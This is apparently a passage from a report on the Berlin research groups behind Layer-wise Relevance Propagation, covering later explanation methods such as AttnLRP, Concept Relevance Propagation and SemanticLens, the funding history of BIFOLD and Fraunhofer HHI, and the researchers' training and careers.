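|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Constant attention weights, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Constant attention weights, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP came first in every column, but for different reasons on images and text. On images, most of the gain came from the gamma rule, which reduces noise by giving positive contributions extra weight. Adding this rule to the older method raised the score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new attention rules added only 0.13. On text, neither method used the gamma rule, so the large gains there are better evidence for the new attention rules.

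AttnLRP also did well in a question-answering test with Mixtral 8x7b, a model that routes each token through some of several "expert" subnetworks. The token it ranked most relevant lay within the correct answer in 96% of cases, compared with 50% when attention weights were treated as constant. However, AtMan, a method that suppresses tokens one at a time, matched the full extent of the answer better. AttnLRP needs only about one backward pass, while AtMan needs more computation as the text gets longer.

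Later papers reopened the question of conservation. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers lose relevance because they ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's place in the sequence. *HiLRP* (2026) found that 29% of relevance survives in vision transformers with AttnLRP's softmax rule and 82% with constant attention weights, but the softmax rule located objects better on one of these networks. The Berlin groups had seen the same conflict between conservation and heatmap quality in 2015, when an epsilon rule that broke conservation gave the best heatmaps for an older classifier.

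### From "where" to "what"

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the network's output, but often not which feature in that part mattered. If it marks a bird's head, the network may have responded to the colour of a stripe, the shape of the eye, or both. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues addressed this problem with two techniques in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

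Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) performs LRP's usual backward pass but, at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all neurons except the selected ones to zero. In the earlier example of a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, h1 has a relevance of 6 and h2 a relevance of −1. The inputs get 3 and 3 if only h1 passes its relevance on, and −2 and 1 if only h2 does. These add up to 1 and 4, the ordinary LRP result, so CRP splits one heatmap into several that sum to it. In image networks, the user usually selects a channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the picture.

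The other technique, Relevance Maximization, helps people work out what a channel responds to. Achtibat and colleagues collected the pictures in which the channel had the most relevance, rather than the usual choice of pictures that activate it most, because a strongly active channel may contribute little to the prediction. In a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the two techniques separated channels for dots, a red spot and black eyes, and the dots contributed most.

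The researchers used CRP to trace a watermark in ImageNet pictures of safes. One channel that responded to the thin white lettering was also relevant for whistles, mops, screws and can openers, whose pictures had similar watermarks. But the network also used this channel to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Removing the channel would therefore eliminate a Clever Hans cue for some classes but also a legitimate cue for others.

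They also tested whether people could use the explanations. They trained one image classifier to rely on a black border around the picture and another to ignore it. Participants recruited online, 25 for each explanation method, judged from the explanations whether the border had influenced the prediction. With the new techniques, they recognised its influence in 89.1% of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6%. Grad-CAM came second with 74.9% and 52.6%. Participants who saw heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path, were the most confident but did little better than guessing.

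The participants did best with the CRP explanations but found them the least clear. They knew which flaw to look for, so the study does not show that people would discover an unknown flaw this way.

### Directions instead of neurons

CRP works best if each channel stands for one recognisable feature, but often a channel mixes several features or a feature is spread over many channels. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues therefore looked for directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

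They used a virtual layer that rotates the activations into new directions and back again, so the network's output stays the same. The relevance of a direction u is

R_u = (u · a)(u · c)

where a is the list of activations and c the list of each neuron's relevance divided by its activation, which shows how the prediction responds to that neuron. Suppose a = (3, 1) and c = (1, 2), so the two neurons have relevances of 3 and 2. Along the diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, the relevances are 6 and −1. The total is 5 either way, so the rotation conserves relevance, but it reveals a component that counts against the prediction.

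Principal Relevant Component Analysis (PRCA) finds the directions with the highest average relevance. It resembles principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most, but PRCA ignores variation that doesn't affect the prediction. Disentangled Relevant Subspace Analysis (DRSA) divides the space into several groups of directions. DRSA favours groups that are highly relevant in some pictures and avoids leaving any group with almost no relevance. For a picture of a basketball game, it separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

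The researchers tested the methods by removing image patches in order of relevance, where a lower score is better. On VGG-16 with LRP, a single PRCA direction scored 5.36, compared with 7.92 for the standard technique and 5.97 for the undivided explanation. On two other networks, the undivided explanation did slightly better than PRCA. With four groups, DRSA scored 2.81 and random groups scored 4.07. A version of DRSA that ignored the prediction scored 3.20, and on one newer network it tied with DRSA at 1.96. Looking for relevance therefore helped in most cases, but much of the benefit came simply from finding structure in the activations.

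### Auditing a whole network

With CRP or DRSA, somebody still has to look at example pictures and decide what each component means, which takes too long for thousands of neurons. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, handed this job to another neural network. SemanticLens has three steps:

1. For each neuron, collect the pictures that activate it most, about 30 of them, and use CRP to crop each one to the part that matters.
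2. Feed the crops to a network such as CLIP and average the resulting lists of numbers. Because CLIP represents texts and pictures in the same way, a user can now search for neurons by typing a word.
3. Use CRP to calculate how relevant each neuron is for a particular prediction.

Researchers can also use the method to check a network against a list of valid and misleading features. In the image network ResNet50v2, for example, the category "ox" depended partly on horns and fur but also on palm trees, carts and Indian people. To check this, the HHI researchers generated pictures containing the misleading features but no ox. With all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers in more than half the pictures. With only one, the network's scores for "ox" were almost always lower than for real oxen.

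In an audit of 26 other categories, every one relied on at least some misleading or background features, such as snow for "shovel". A single relevant background neuron was enough for a category to fail, so the result shows that such cues are common but not that they often cause errors.

The HHI researchers tested whether findings from SemanticLens could be used to repair a VGG-16 network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. The network had learned some of the signs that dermatologists use, but SemanticLens correctly showed that it also treated red skin and plasters as evidence against melanoma. Removing the 40 neurons that matched these unwanted cues, out of 512 in the second-to-last layer, barely helped. When the researchers tinted the pictures red, accuracy on harmless and other non-melanoma cases still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining the network, with such distractions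 added to the pictures at random, greatly reduced the problem.

LRP has a smaller role here than in the earlier work. CRP crops the pictures and ranks the neurons, but CLIP supplies the neurons' meanings, and conservation does not guarantee that these are right. The Clever Hans study had found that the original CLIP relied too much on text and faces. Dreyer and colleagues used other versions of CLIP. They compared their measures of how clear and how similar neurons are with the judgements of more than 200 people and found correlations above 0.74. This result supports the measures but does not rule out a similar bias in the labels.

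SemanticLens was also less complete for transformers, because CRP was not yet available for vision transformers and the researchers cropped the pictures using enlarged activation maps instead. They left generative models and better ways to evaluate explanations for future work. For language models, the HHI group's AttnLRP software, LXT, already calculates the relevance of individual neurons, and users can change a model's output by activating some of them. In one AttnLRP experiment with the small language model Phi-1.5, the researchers switched off a neuron associated with cold and strongly activated one associated with sweets. The model's output then placed ice bears in a candy store instead of the Arctic.

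## Who paid for the work, and how did its institutions grow?

Bach and colleagues listed each author's funding separately in their 2015 paper. Most of the money came from projects on other subjects, such as network security and brain–computer interfaces. Public money for the Berlin groups grew considerably over the next seven years, first through two research centres with temporary funding and then through BIFOLD, which has had a permanent budget since July 2022.

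### The grants behind the 2015 paper

PROSEC, a network security project paid for by the federal education and research ministry, funded Sebastian Bach. According to PROSEC's *Proactive Security for Convergent Communication*, the project aimed to protect internet telephony and cloud services from attack. The researchers combined honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers, with machine learning that could detect and stop threats automatically. TU Berlin worked on the project with the University of Göttingen and two companies, Alcatel-Lucent Deutschland and Idalab.

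PROSEC was due to run for three years from April 2011, so it should have ended shortly before PLOS ONE received the LRP manuscript in May 2014. It probably ran longer, since MLSEC, the website of a computer security research group that took part, lists PROSEC's dates as 2011 to 2015.

The federal economics ministry funded Binder and Müller through grant 01MQ07018. The LRP paper identifies the grant only by number, but *Insights from Classifying Visual Concepts with Multiple Kernel Learning* (2011) gives the same number for a project named THESEUS. The 2011 paper is about image classifiers that combine several kernels, which are closely related to the bag-of-words image classifiers in the LRP paper. Of all the grants, this one was probably the most relevant to the LRP paper's subject, though it relates to the classifiers and not to the explanations.

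Samek's grant, Adaptive BCI, also came from the education and research ministry. Müller's group had long worked on brain–computer interfaces with a neurotechnology group at TU Berlin and neurologists at the Charité. The joint programme's website, BBCI, gives as examples a system for moving a mouse pointer with brain waves and medical tools for people with muscle wasting or paralysis of all four limbs.

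Müller, who held a second post at Korea University, also had money from the Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC) and from Brain Korea 21, a South Korean programme that supports universities. Klauschen's money came from the Human Frontier Science Program. According to a Merrimack College library guide, this programme supports basic research on how living organisms work and favours teams that combine biologists with scientists from fields such as physics or computer science. Bach and colleagues gave the number of Klauschen's grant but not its subject. Montavon had no grant because TU Berlin employed him in Müller's group for research and teaching.

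Judging by their names and descriptions, none of these grants was for explainability. Their dates also make it unlikely that anyone applied for them with LRP in mind. German federal grant numbers seem to include the year of the award, as in those for PROSEC (16BY1145), which started in 2011, and BBDC (01IS14013A), which started in 2014. If the pattern holds, THESEUS dates from 2007 and Adaptive BCI (01GQ1115) from 2011. Only the BBDC grant was both recent and broad enough to have included LRP from the start, and it provided only part of one author's funding.

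A funding statement shows who paid the authors, but not how they spent their time. Researchers often work on a related problem alongside the project they are paid to do. Bach and colleagues wrote that the funders had no role in designing the study or deciding to publish it. LRP therefore seems to be a by-product of funding for applied machine learning and of a university post held by one of the four authors who developed the theory.

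Another of Müller's grants was more closely related to explainability, although the LRP paper does not mention it. From 2012 to 2017, the German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a project on how deep networks learn useful representations of data, according to DFG's *Learning Concepts in Deep Networks*. DFG's list of publications from the project includes Montavon's doctoral thesis, *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, and a 2013 article on kernel methods with "explanation" in its title. The list also includes a paper on predicting the energies of molecules, so this was not a grant for explainability either.

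### How the mix changed

Montavon (2017) and his co-authors listed fewer funders in the journal version of their paper on deep Taylor decomposition, the theory that justified some of LRP's rules:

| Source of money | LRP paper, 2015 | Deep Taylor paper, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal education and research ministry | PROSEC, Adaptive BCI, BBDC | BBDC |
| Federal economics ministry | THESEUS | – |
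| DFG | – | grant MU 987/17-1 |
| TU Berlin | Montavon's post | – |
| South Korea | Brain Korea 21 | Brain Korea 21 Plus |
| Singapore | – | start-up grant from Binder's university |
| International | Human Frontier Science Program | – |

The funders changed partly because the list of authors changed. Klauschen did not work on the second paper, so the Human Frontier Science Program was no longer listed. But Bach and Samek worked on both papers, and the projects that had funded them in 2015 are not listed in the second. The only German funders left were BBDC and the DFG.

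The DFG grant is probably the one for deep networks. Its dates fit, and the other three completed grants that the DFG lists under Müller's name were for kernel methods, chemical informatics and brain–computer interfaces. If so, the theory of LRP, unlike the original method, had support from a grant for basic research on neural networks.

In the 2021 review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, published in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, four of the five authors listed the BIFOLD centre as an affiliation. The fifth, Lapuschkin, listed only Fraunhofer HHI. These affiliations show that the researchers had begun to present themselves as part of the centre, but not who paid for the paper.

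### From two centres to BIFOLD

BIFOLD grew out of two centres at TU Berlin, BBDC and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning (BZML). The education and research ministry had funded BBDC from 2014 and BZML from 2018, both with fixed-term project money. Müller co-directed BBDC and directed BZML, according to a biography published by EMBC, a biomedical engineering conference. He had previously directed the Bernstein Center for Neurotechnology for five years. The biography, which mentions BZML but not yet BIFOLD, reports that he directly supervised 30 full-time researchers.

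On 15 January 2020, the ministry, the Berlin government and TU Berlin announced the merger of the two centres. The ministry added 18 million euros to its earlier promise, according to TU Berlin's *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* (2020). This brought the federal total for 2019 to 2022 to more than 32 million euros, so the earlier promise must have been about 14 million. The State of Berlin promised eight new professorships in artificial intelligence at TU Berlin and the Freie Universität Berlin, and had 3.5 million euros for them in its budget at the time. The extra federal money was part of a national strategy, under which the ministry doubled the 64 million euros it had originally planned for Germany's AI centres over the same four years.

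Anja Karliczek, then research minister, said that BIFOLD would also focus on ethics and on the transparency and explainability of AI systems. She thought this distinguished German AI research from that on other continents. By 2020, explainability had become a political argument for funding the centre. But the announcement does not reserve any of the 18 million euros for explainability, and it lists the centre's main goals as researching big data and machine learning, developing tools, and training specialists.

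Müller went further in BIFOLD's *Message from the Directors*. Until about four years earlier, he said, everyone had complained that deep learning was a black box, and "we could change that here in our centre" by solving a complicated mathematical problem. His claim fairly describes BBDC's part in deep Taylor decomposition, which the centre helped to fund, though that theory covered only some of LRP's rules. But it gives the centre too much credit for LRP itself. BBDC was one of three funders supporting one of the LRP paper's six authors, and its funding began only in the year they submitted the paper.

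The merger that formed BIFOLD is most accurately described as beginning in 2019 and becoming public in January 2020, though sources disagree about the founding date. BIFOLD's page about the institute dates the merger to 2019, while a joint press release from 2022, BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research “Made In Berlin”*, dates the institute's emergence to 2020. Both dates are defensible because the federal funding period for the merged centre started in 2019, but the public announcement came on 15 January 2020, and TU Berlin's press release of that day still described the merger as under way.

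### Permanent funding

BIFOLD still depended on project money at that point. On 13 November 2020, the federal government and five states agreed to jointly fund five AI centres, including BIFOLD. They reached the agreement at the Joint Science Conference, where the federal and state governments coordinate research funding. A committee of federal and state representatives set the amounts on 17 December 2021, after a scientific review.

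Since 1 July 2022, BIFOLD has received 22 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from the State of Berlin. It is one of five centres that share about 100 million euros a year. Since 2023, each centre has received between 19.2 and 22 million, which puts BIFOLD at the top of the range.

The increase came mainly from the state of Berlin. The federal government had planned to spend an average of just over 8 million euros a year on BIFOLD and its predecessors from 2019 to 2022. Its share of the permanent budget is 11 million euros a year, about a third more. Berlin had previously contributed professorships, for which 3.5 million euros were set aside in 2020, and now matches the federal share every year. Because the new funding has no end date, BIFOLD can plan beyond the few years that project funding normally lasts. Governments can still change its budget, however.

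BIFOLD celebrated with a research symposium on 15 and 16 September 2022 and a closing ceremony at the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, according to TU Berlin's *Bifold Opening Ceromony*. By then the Charité had joined as its institutional partner. The hospital's chief executive, Heyo Kroemer, wanted the centre to help make clinical data usable for patient care. Müller and his co-director, the database researcher Volker Markl, said their mission was to develop "innovative, efficient, sustainable and explainable AI systems".

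BIFOLD still receives permanent funding. It now lists its funders as the State of Berlin and the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space, as the federal research ministry has been called since 2025.

### How much went to explainability?

The 22 million euros fund the whole BIFOLD centre, and much of its work is unrelated to explaining neural networks. BIFOLD now has 14 research groups, more than 150 employees and a graduate school. Several groups work on databases, including one that specialises in processing data streams spread over many machines. Others analyse satellite data, defend computer systems against attacks or simulate molecules.

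BIFOLD lists explainable AI as one of its main themes, but only two of the 14 groups, Müller's Machine Learning group and a group for explainable machine learning in medicine, mention explanation or interpretability in their names or short descriptions. Müller's group also works on other subjects, such as anomaly detection, and researchers elsewhere in the centre may use or develop explanation methods without advertising it.

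The announcements of 2020 and 2022 break the money down by payer, not by research subject, so they cannot show how much went to explainability or to LRP. Two fourteenths of the budget would not be a sound estimate, because the groups probably differ in size and part of the money goes to teaching and administration.

The centre also had a training role. At the 2022 ceremony, TU Berlin's president, Geraldine Rauch, said that the predecessor projects had trained more than 160 doctoral candidates and 420 master's students. About 1,800 students a year were attending the university's introductory lecture in big data management and machine learning. In 2020, Müller said that 637 students were registered for his special lecture on machine learning, up from about 50 five years earlier. Some of these students may later have worked on explanation, but most of the teaching served the wider demand for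 AI specialists.

### The HHI group becomes a department

Explanation research at Fraunhofer HHI started as a small part of an institute for video and communications technology. Samek founded the Machine Learning Group there in 2014. *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) still listed his address as the institute's Department of Video Coding & Analytics.

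HHI later created a separate department for artificial intelligence and put Samek in charge. This must have happened between 2019 and 2021, most likely in 2020 or early 2021. BIFOLD's announcement is undated, but it describes Samek as a BIFOLD fellow, so it cannot be older than BIFOLD, which became public only in January 2020. The Berlin review accepted for publication in 2021 already lists the new department as his address.

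The department was meant to bring more of HHI's AI research into industry. BIFOLD named explainable AI and neural network compression in particular. Compression makes networks smaller so that they need less memory and computing power. Samek wanted the department to make AI trustworthy and practical. The focus on industry also suited HHI's need to win outside contracts.

HHI's work was linked to TU Berlin's centres before the department existed. A 2019 speaker profile from the Applied Machine Learning Days conference describes Samek as associated with BBDC, and he later became a fellow of BIFOLD. BIFOLD's fellows come from universities, hospitals and research institutes that work with it, so the title does not mean that BIFOLD paid for the HHI department.

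TU Berlin appointed Samek as a professor from 1 May 2022, two months before BIFOLD's permanent funding began. This let him lead a university group as well as a department at a Fraunhofer institute. Müller had held a similar double role between 2006 and 2008.

### Grants for explainability itself

At least one later grant was explicitly for explainability. From January 2019 to December 2021, the Berlin Mathematics Research Center, MATH+, funded a project at HHI with Müller and the mathematician Gitta Kutyniok, then at TU Berlin, as partners. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Quantifying Uncertainties in Explainable AI*, most research on deep learning had been driven by experiments, and the project was meant to supply more theory. The researchers wanted to identify which features of the input mattered most for a decision and to calculate how uncertain that decision was.

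The money came indirectly from the DFG, which funds MATH+ as one of its clusters of excellence, large research networks that usually involve several institutions. The project started almost three and a half years after the LRP paper appeared. By then the Berlin groups had published their main rules, a theory for some of those rules and a way to score heatmaps, so the dedicated money helped to extend existing research.

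Some European money came earlier, before LRP was developed. The 2011 paper on visual concepts had support from PASCAL2, a research network funded by the European Community, as well as from THESEUS and the DFG. Samek held a scholarship from the European Union's Erasmus Mundus programme and had further support from the German National Academic Foundation and a DFG research training group. These awards helped pay for researchers and for earlier image classifiers, but they were not grants for LRP.

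It is harder to establish whether industry contributed money. Alcatel-Lucent and Idalab were partners in PROSEC, but the project description lists only the federal ministry as a funder. The companies may have contributed staff, data or equipment, or they may have received part of the federal grant. Their involvement shows that Bach's funding came from a project with industrial uses, but not that a company paid for LRP.

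## Who trained whom, and where did the researchers go?

The 2015 LRP paper had six authors, four of whom still lead research in Berlin. Müller is at TU Berlin and BIFOLD, Samek and Lapuschkin are at HHI, and Montavon is at the Charité. Binder left for Singapore. Klauschen took part as a medical partner, so he does not belong to the line of doctoral supervisors and students.

It is harder to establish who trained whom. In Germany, the supervisor guides a doctoral thesis, reviewers assess the finished text, and the faculty awards the degree. The supervisor is usually also a reviewer, but the other reviewers may have had nothing to do with the work. Co-authors of a candidate's papers may have been supervisors, reviewers or neither.

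### Müller and Montavon

According to his BIFOLD biography, Müller earned a diploma in mathematical physics (1989) and a doctorate in theoretical computer science (1992), both from the University of Karlsruhe. The biography does not name his doctoral supervisor, but it lists Shun-ichi Amari as the host of his research stay in Tokyo in 1994 and 1995. Amari founded information geometry, which uses geometry to study probability distributions. The two stayed in touch, and Müller presented Amari with an honorary doctorate from TU Berlin in 2025.

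Montavon's supervision is the best documented. He took a master's degree at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in 2009 and defended his thesis, *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, at TU Berlin on 29 October 2013. The title page names Manfred Opper as chair of the committee and Müller and the neural network researchers Yoshua Bengio and Léon Bottou as reviewers. In the acknowledgements, Montavon thanks Müller as his advisor and credits him with the overall idea of the thesis. He also thanks Mikio Braun and Anatole von Lilienfeld for their advice on kernel methods and quantum chemistry.

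Most of the thesis came from five papers. Müller is the last author of all five, usually the senior researcher's position in machine learning papers, and Braun is an author of three. From the papers alone, a reader could identify the right people but not tell which of the two was the official supervisor.

The thesis asked what each layer of a deep network does to the data. Montavon measured how similar two inputs x and x′ look to the network at layer l:

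k_l(x, x′) = k(f_l ∘ … ∘ f_1(x), f_l ∘ … ∘ f_1(x′))

where f_1 to f_l are the calculations of the first l layers and k is a standard kernel. Two sevens drawn in different places may have few pixels in common and so look dissimilar at the input, but similar at a higher layer. From these similarities, he calculated the main directions in which the data vary at each layer. He then counted how many of the leading directions were needed to predict the labels, and treated whatever they could not predict as noise. Both quantities fell from layer to layer in trained networks, though noise in the learning process disturbed the effect.

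Montavon's thesis gave him several years' practice in analysing a network layer by layer before he helped develop LRP's theory. Although its title includes the word "layer-wise", the thesis was not an early version of LRP, because it described how a network organises a whole data set, while LRP explains one prediction at a time.

A Nokia scholarship, later extended as a TU Berlin stipend, paid for the first part of Montavon's doctorate, and DFG grant MU 987/17-1 paid for the second. That grant, which later supported deep Taylor decomposition, was therefore almost certainly the one for the DFG's project on deep networks.

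### Samek, Binder and Lapuschkin

Samek studied computer science at Humboldt University in Berlin from 2004 to 2010 and received his doctorate from TU Berlin in 2014, with the highest grade. The German National Library's record of his thesis, *On robust spatial filtering of EEG in nonstationary environments*, also lists Müller, Cuntai Guan and Fabien Lotte, without giving their roles. They were probably the reviewers, since Guan and Lotte both work on brain–computer interfaces. Müller probably also supervised the thesis, as he did Montavon's. Motoaki Kawanabe of Fraunhofer FIRST co-wrote many of Samek's early papers and may have guided some of the work.

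Samek's thesis was about reading commands from brain signals. An EEG cap has many electrodes, and a spatial filter combines their signals into one:

s(t) = Σ_i w_i x_i(t)

where x_i(t) is the signal of electrode i at time t and w_i is its weight. The weights should bring out the brain activity of interest, such as an imagined hand movement. But a single blink or loose electrode during calibration can distort them, and brain signals also change between calibration and use. According to Samek's 2016 summary article of the same title, the thesis developed ways to constrain the weights and a more robust method for estimating the filters. It also recast the choice of a filter as a problem in information geometry, Amari's field, which led to a family of algorithms that are less sensitive to outliers. The German Informatics Society included a summary in its volume of outstanding dissertations from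 2014.

Neither Montavon's thesis nor Samek's was about explaining predictions. Samek came to LRP through a second line of work, on image classification, which he had begun as a student. His web page lists eight conference and workshop papers with Binder from 2009 to 2011, most of them about classifying images. Some are easy to miss because Samek published as Wojciech Wojcikiewicz until 2011. A book chapter by Binder, Samek and Müller on recognising visual concepts lists both Fraunhofer FIRST and TU Berlin as addresses for Binder and Samek. So by the time the LRP manuscript reached PLOS ONE in 2014, Binder and Samek had been working together for about five years on the kind of classifier that the first half of the paper explains.

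It is not established who supervised Binder's doctorate. His papers with Müller, Kawanabe and Samek make Müller a plausible candidate, but a joint paper is not evidence of supervision.

The same is true of Lapuschkin. He has a Dr. rer. nat., a German doctorate in the sciences, but his Fraunhofer HHI publication list has no section for theses. Its earliest item is a 2014 paper with Guido Schwenk on detecting anomalies in cloud applications for media. That subject fits PROSEC, the network security project that was funding him when he worked on LRP. Like Samek, he seems to have come to explanation from another field.

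| Researcher | Doctorate | Supervisor | Latest documented post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus-Robert Müller | Karlsruhe, 1992 | not established | Chair at TU Berlin, co-director of BIFOLD |
| Grégoire Montavon | *On Layer-Wise Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, TU Berlin, 2013 | Müller | Professor at the Charité, group leader at BIFOLD |
| Wojciech Samek | *On robust spatial filtering of EEG in nonstationary environments*, TU Berlin, 2014 | probably Müller | Head of AI at HHI, professor at TU Berlin |
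| Sebastian Lapuschkin | Dr. rer. nat., title not established | not established | Joint head of HHI's explainability group |
| Alexander Binder | not established | not established | Singapore, then Oslo |
| Christopher Anders | Müller's group, 2024, title not established | probably Müller | Postdoc in Japan (2024) |
| Leila Arras | in progress | not established | Doctoral researcher at HHI |
| Reduan Achtibat, Maximilian Dreyer, Frederik Pahde, Leander Weber | none listed in March 2026 | not established | HHI's explainability group |

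### Where the founders went

Binder was the first of the LRP authors to leave Berlin. By 2015 he had a second affiliation in Singapore, and by 2016 Samek and colleagues listed him only there. He later moved to the University of Oslo, which probably explains why HHI's web page about LRP credits Oslo. He was still writing papers with Samek and Lapuschkin in 2025.

Montavon has moved between institutions within Berlin. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) still listed him at TU Berlin. He then led a junior research group, described in BIFOLD's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, with an address on the campus of the Freie Universität Berlin. The group aimed to close the gap between existing explanation methods and what people need from them in practice. According to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*, he is now a professor at the Charité, leads a research group at BIFOLD and applies his research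 to medicine.

Lapuschkin has worked at HHI since at least 2015. He and the three other founders who remained in Berlin each work mainly for a university, a university hospital or Fraunhofer.

It is harder to find out whether younger members have gone to AI companies or safety organisations, because institutes rarely update the profiles of people who have left. Anders is an exception, and according to BIFOLD's *Machine Learning*, he defended his thesis in Müller's group at the beginning of 2024 and then moved to Japan as a postdoctoral researcher. Some links with industry did not require anyone to leave for good, such as the team from TU Berlin and Google Brain that developed PatternAttribution.

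### The next generation

Anders's papers show how little the boundary between the two Berlin groups mattered. He was a doctoral candidate at the university, but his 2022 paper on finding and removing Clever Hans effects had Lapuschkin, from HHI, as its last author and Müller and Samek as co-authors. In 2021 the same four and David Neumann released a preprint on software for analysing explanations across whole data sets. PLOS ONE published the paper in January 2026, two years after Anders had left.

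For several other researchers, only co-authorship is documented:

- Maximilian Alber was the first author of the paper on the iNNvestigate software. It has ten authors, including Montavon, Samek and Müller, and any of the three could have supervised him.
- Jacob Kauffmann wrote a 2022 book chapter on explaining unsupervised models with the same three.
- Pattarawat Chormai was still publishing with Müller and Montavon in January 2026.

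Thomas Schnake, a lead author on the study of conservation in transformers, was listed on the web page of Müller's group in 2024, so he was a member then. The listing does not show who supervised him.

The order of authors suggests that a third generation of researchers is forming at HHI. Weber was the last author of a 2025 paper on using relevance to decide which parts of the input to hide during training, and Achtibat of a 2026 paper on language models. Samek and Lapuschkin are also authors of both papers but left the last place to their younger colleagues. Weber and Achtibat were therefore probably guiding the first authors' work, although HHI listed no doctorate for either of them in March 2026.

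### Is Marina Höhne's group a branch of the school?

Marina Höhne leads a neighbouring group that also works on explanation. Lapuschkin's publication list, which ends in 2023, contains two papers from that year with Anna Hedström as first author and Höhne as last. One presents Quantus, a software toolkit for testing explanations, and the other is about how to evaluate such tests. Samek and Lapuschkin co-wrote both, and Weber and Dilyara Bareeva also worked on Quantus. The list has no paper with Kirill Bykov, another researcher associated with Höhne.

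By March 2026 Bareeva was a member of HHI's explainability group. A shared toolkit and a shared member make Höhne's group a close partner. Calling it a branch of the school, in the sense of a doctoral lineage, would require evidence that Höhne or her group's members had trained with Müller, Samek or another member of the school, and joint papers are not evidence of that.

### The HHI group in 2026

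In March 2026 Fraunhofer HHI listed 26 members of its explainability group besides its heads, Samek and Lapuschkin. Only one of the 26, René Pascal Klausen, had a doctoral title on the list. The list may have been out of date, but most of the members were probably working towards a doctorate or had not started one.

Most of the researchers behind HHI's recent methods were still there. The list included Achtibat and Dreyer, the Concept Relevance Propagation paper's first two authors; Jim Berend, who developed SemanticLens with Dreyer; and Arras, who had already published with Samek, Montavon and Müller in 2016. Sayed Hatefi, *AttnLRP*'s second author, was not on it.

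The group now works on much more than LRP. Klausen, Jonas Naujoks and others study networks that learn to solve physics equations, and have used explanation methods to choose better training data for them. Galip Ümit Yolcu and Moritz Weckbecker trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it. Piotr Komorowski and Bareeva have worked on visual explanations for statistical tests in biomedical imaging.

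The group working on explanation is one of three in HHI's AI department. According to Fraunhofer HHI, the other two are a group for applied machine learning, led by Jackie Ma, and one for efficient deep learning, led by Karsten Müller, which covers distributed training and network compression.

### Training at two institutions

Fraunhofer institutes cannot award doctorates, so doctoral researchers at HHI also need a university. Arras, who took her master's degree at TU Berlin, is one example. BIFOLD's *Leila Arras* describes her as a doctoral researcher and research associate at HHI and a member of the BIFOLD Graduate School.

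In this kind of arrangement, the institute provides the job, the project and day-to-day guidance, while a professor at the university takes formal responsibility for the thesis. Samek led the HHI group without a professorship before May 2022, so his doctoral researchers would normally have needed someone else, such as Müller, as their formal supervisor. Since then he has been able to both guide their daily work and formally supervise their theses.

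A paper's author list still does not show who has which role. The SemanticLens paper lists the video coding researcher Thomas Wiegand, Samek and Lapuschkin as its last three authors. All three could have advised Dreyer, the first author, and his thesis would name any official supervisor among them.

The arrangement is older than the HHI group. Samek had worked under it as a junior researcher at both Fraunhofer FIRST and TU Berlin before he started his own group.

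He also stayed connected to TU Berlin through teaching. He gave a seminar there on machine learning for biomedical engineering in the summer of 2014, eight years before his professorship, and one on deep learning the following summer. From the winter of 2015/16 he taught a lecture course called Cognitive Algorithms for six semesters in a row, and in 2020 he took on the university's main machine learning lectures. Since the winter of 2023/24 he has regularly taught responsible AI. This teaching gave HHI early contact with students who might later want a doctoral post, although it is not known how many of the group's members came that way.

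Müller's group has to share out supervision for a different reason. It is too large for one professor to guide everyone closely. According to TU Berlin, senior research leads coordinate most of the group's subjects. Shinichi Nakajima, for example, is responsible for probabilistic modelling.

Graduate schools are another route into the Berlin groups. BIFOLD has one, and Samek is on the executive boards of two others: HEIBRiDS, a Berlin research school for data science run with the Helmholtz Association, and ELIZA, which is funded through the German Academic Exchange Service. BIFOLD's page *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek* also lists him as associated faculty at BIOQIC, a DFG graduate school. Through these posts he meets doctoral candidates from other fields and institutions, whose official supervisors may be elsewhere.

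## With whom and where did the Berlin groups publish?

Fraunhofer HHI and TU Berlin run a joint website for their work on explanation, with online demos, software, tutorial slides and a list of publications. The list has 77 papers and two edited books from 2015 to 2024. It gives a venue for every paper, so it can be used to see where the Berlin groups published.

Each paper in the count below belongs to one category, based on its venue rather than its subject. A study of tumour images published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, for example, counts as machine learning. Workshop papers and book chapters have their own categories, and a paper counts as a preprint if the website gives no other venue for it.

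| Type of venue | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Journals of applied fields | 10 | *NeuroImage*, *Nucleic Acids Research* |
| Signal processing and pattern recognition journals | 8 | *Pattern Recognition* (3 papers) |
| Machine learning journals | 7 | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (3) |
| Other computing and engineering journals | 7 | *Information Fusion* (5) |
| General science journals | 5 | *PLOS ONE* (2), *Scientific Reports* (2) |
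| Machine learning conferences | 6 | ICML (2), ICLR (1) |
| Other conferences | 9 | CVPR (2), ICASSP (1) |
| Workshops | 6 | three on images, three on language |
| Book chapters | 11 | eight in books that Müller and Samek co-edited |
| Preprints only | 8 | – |

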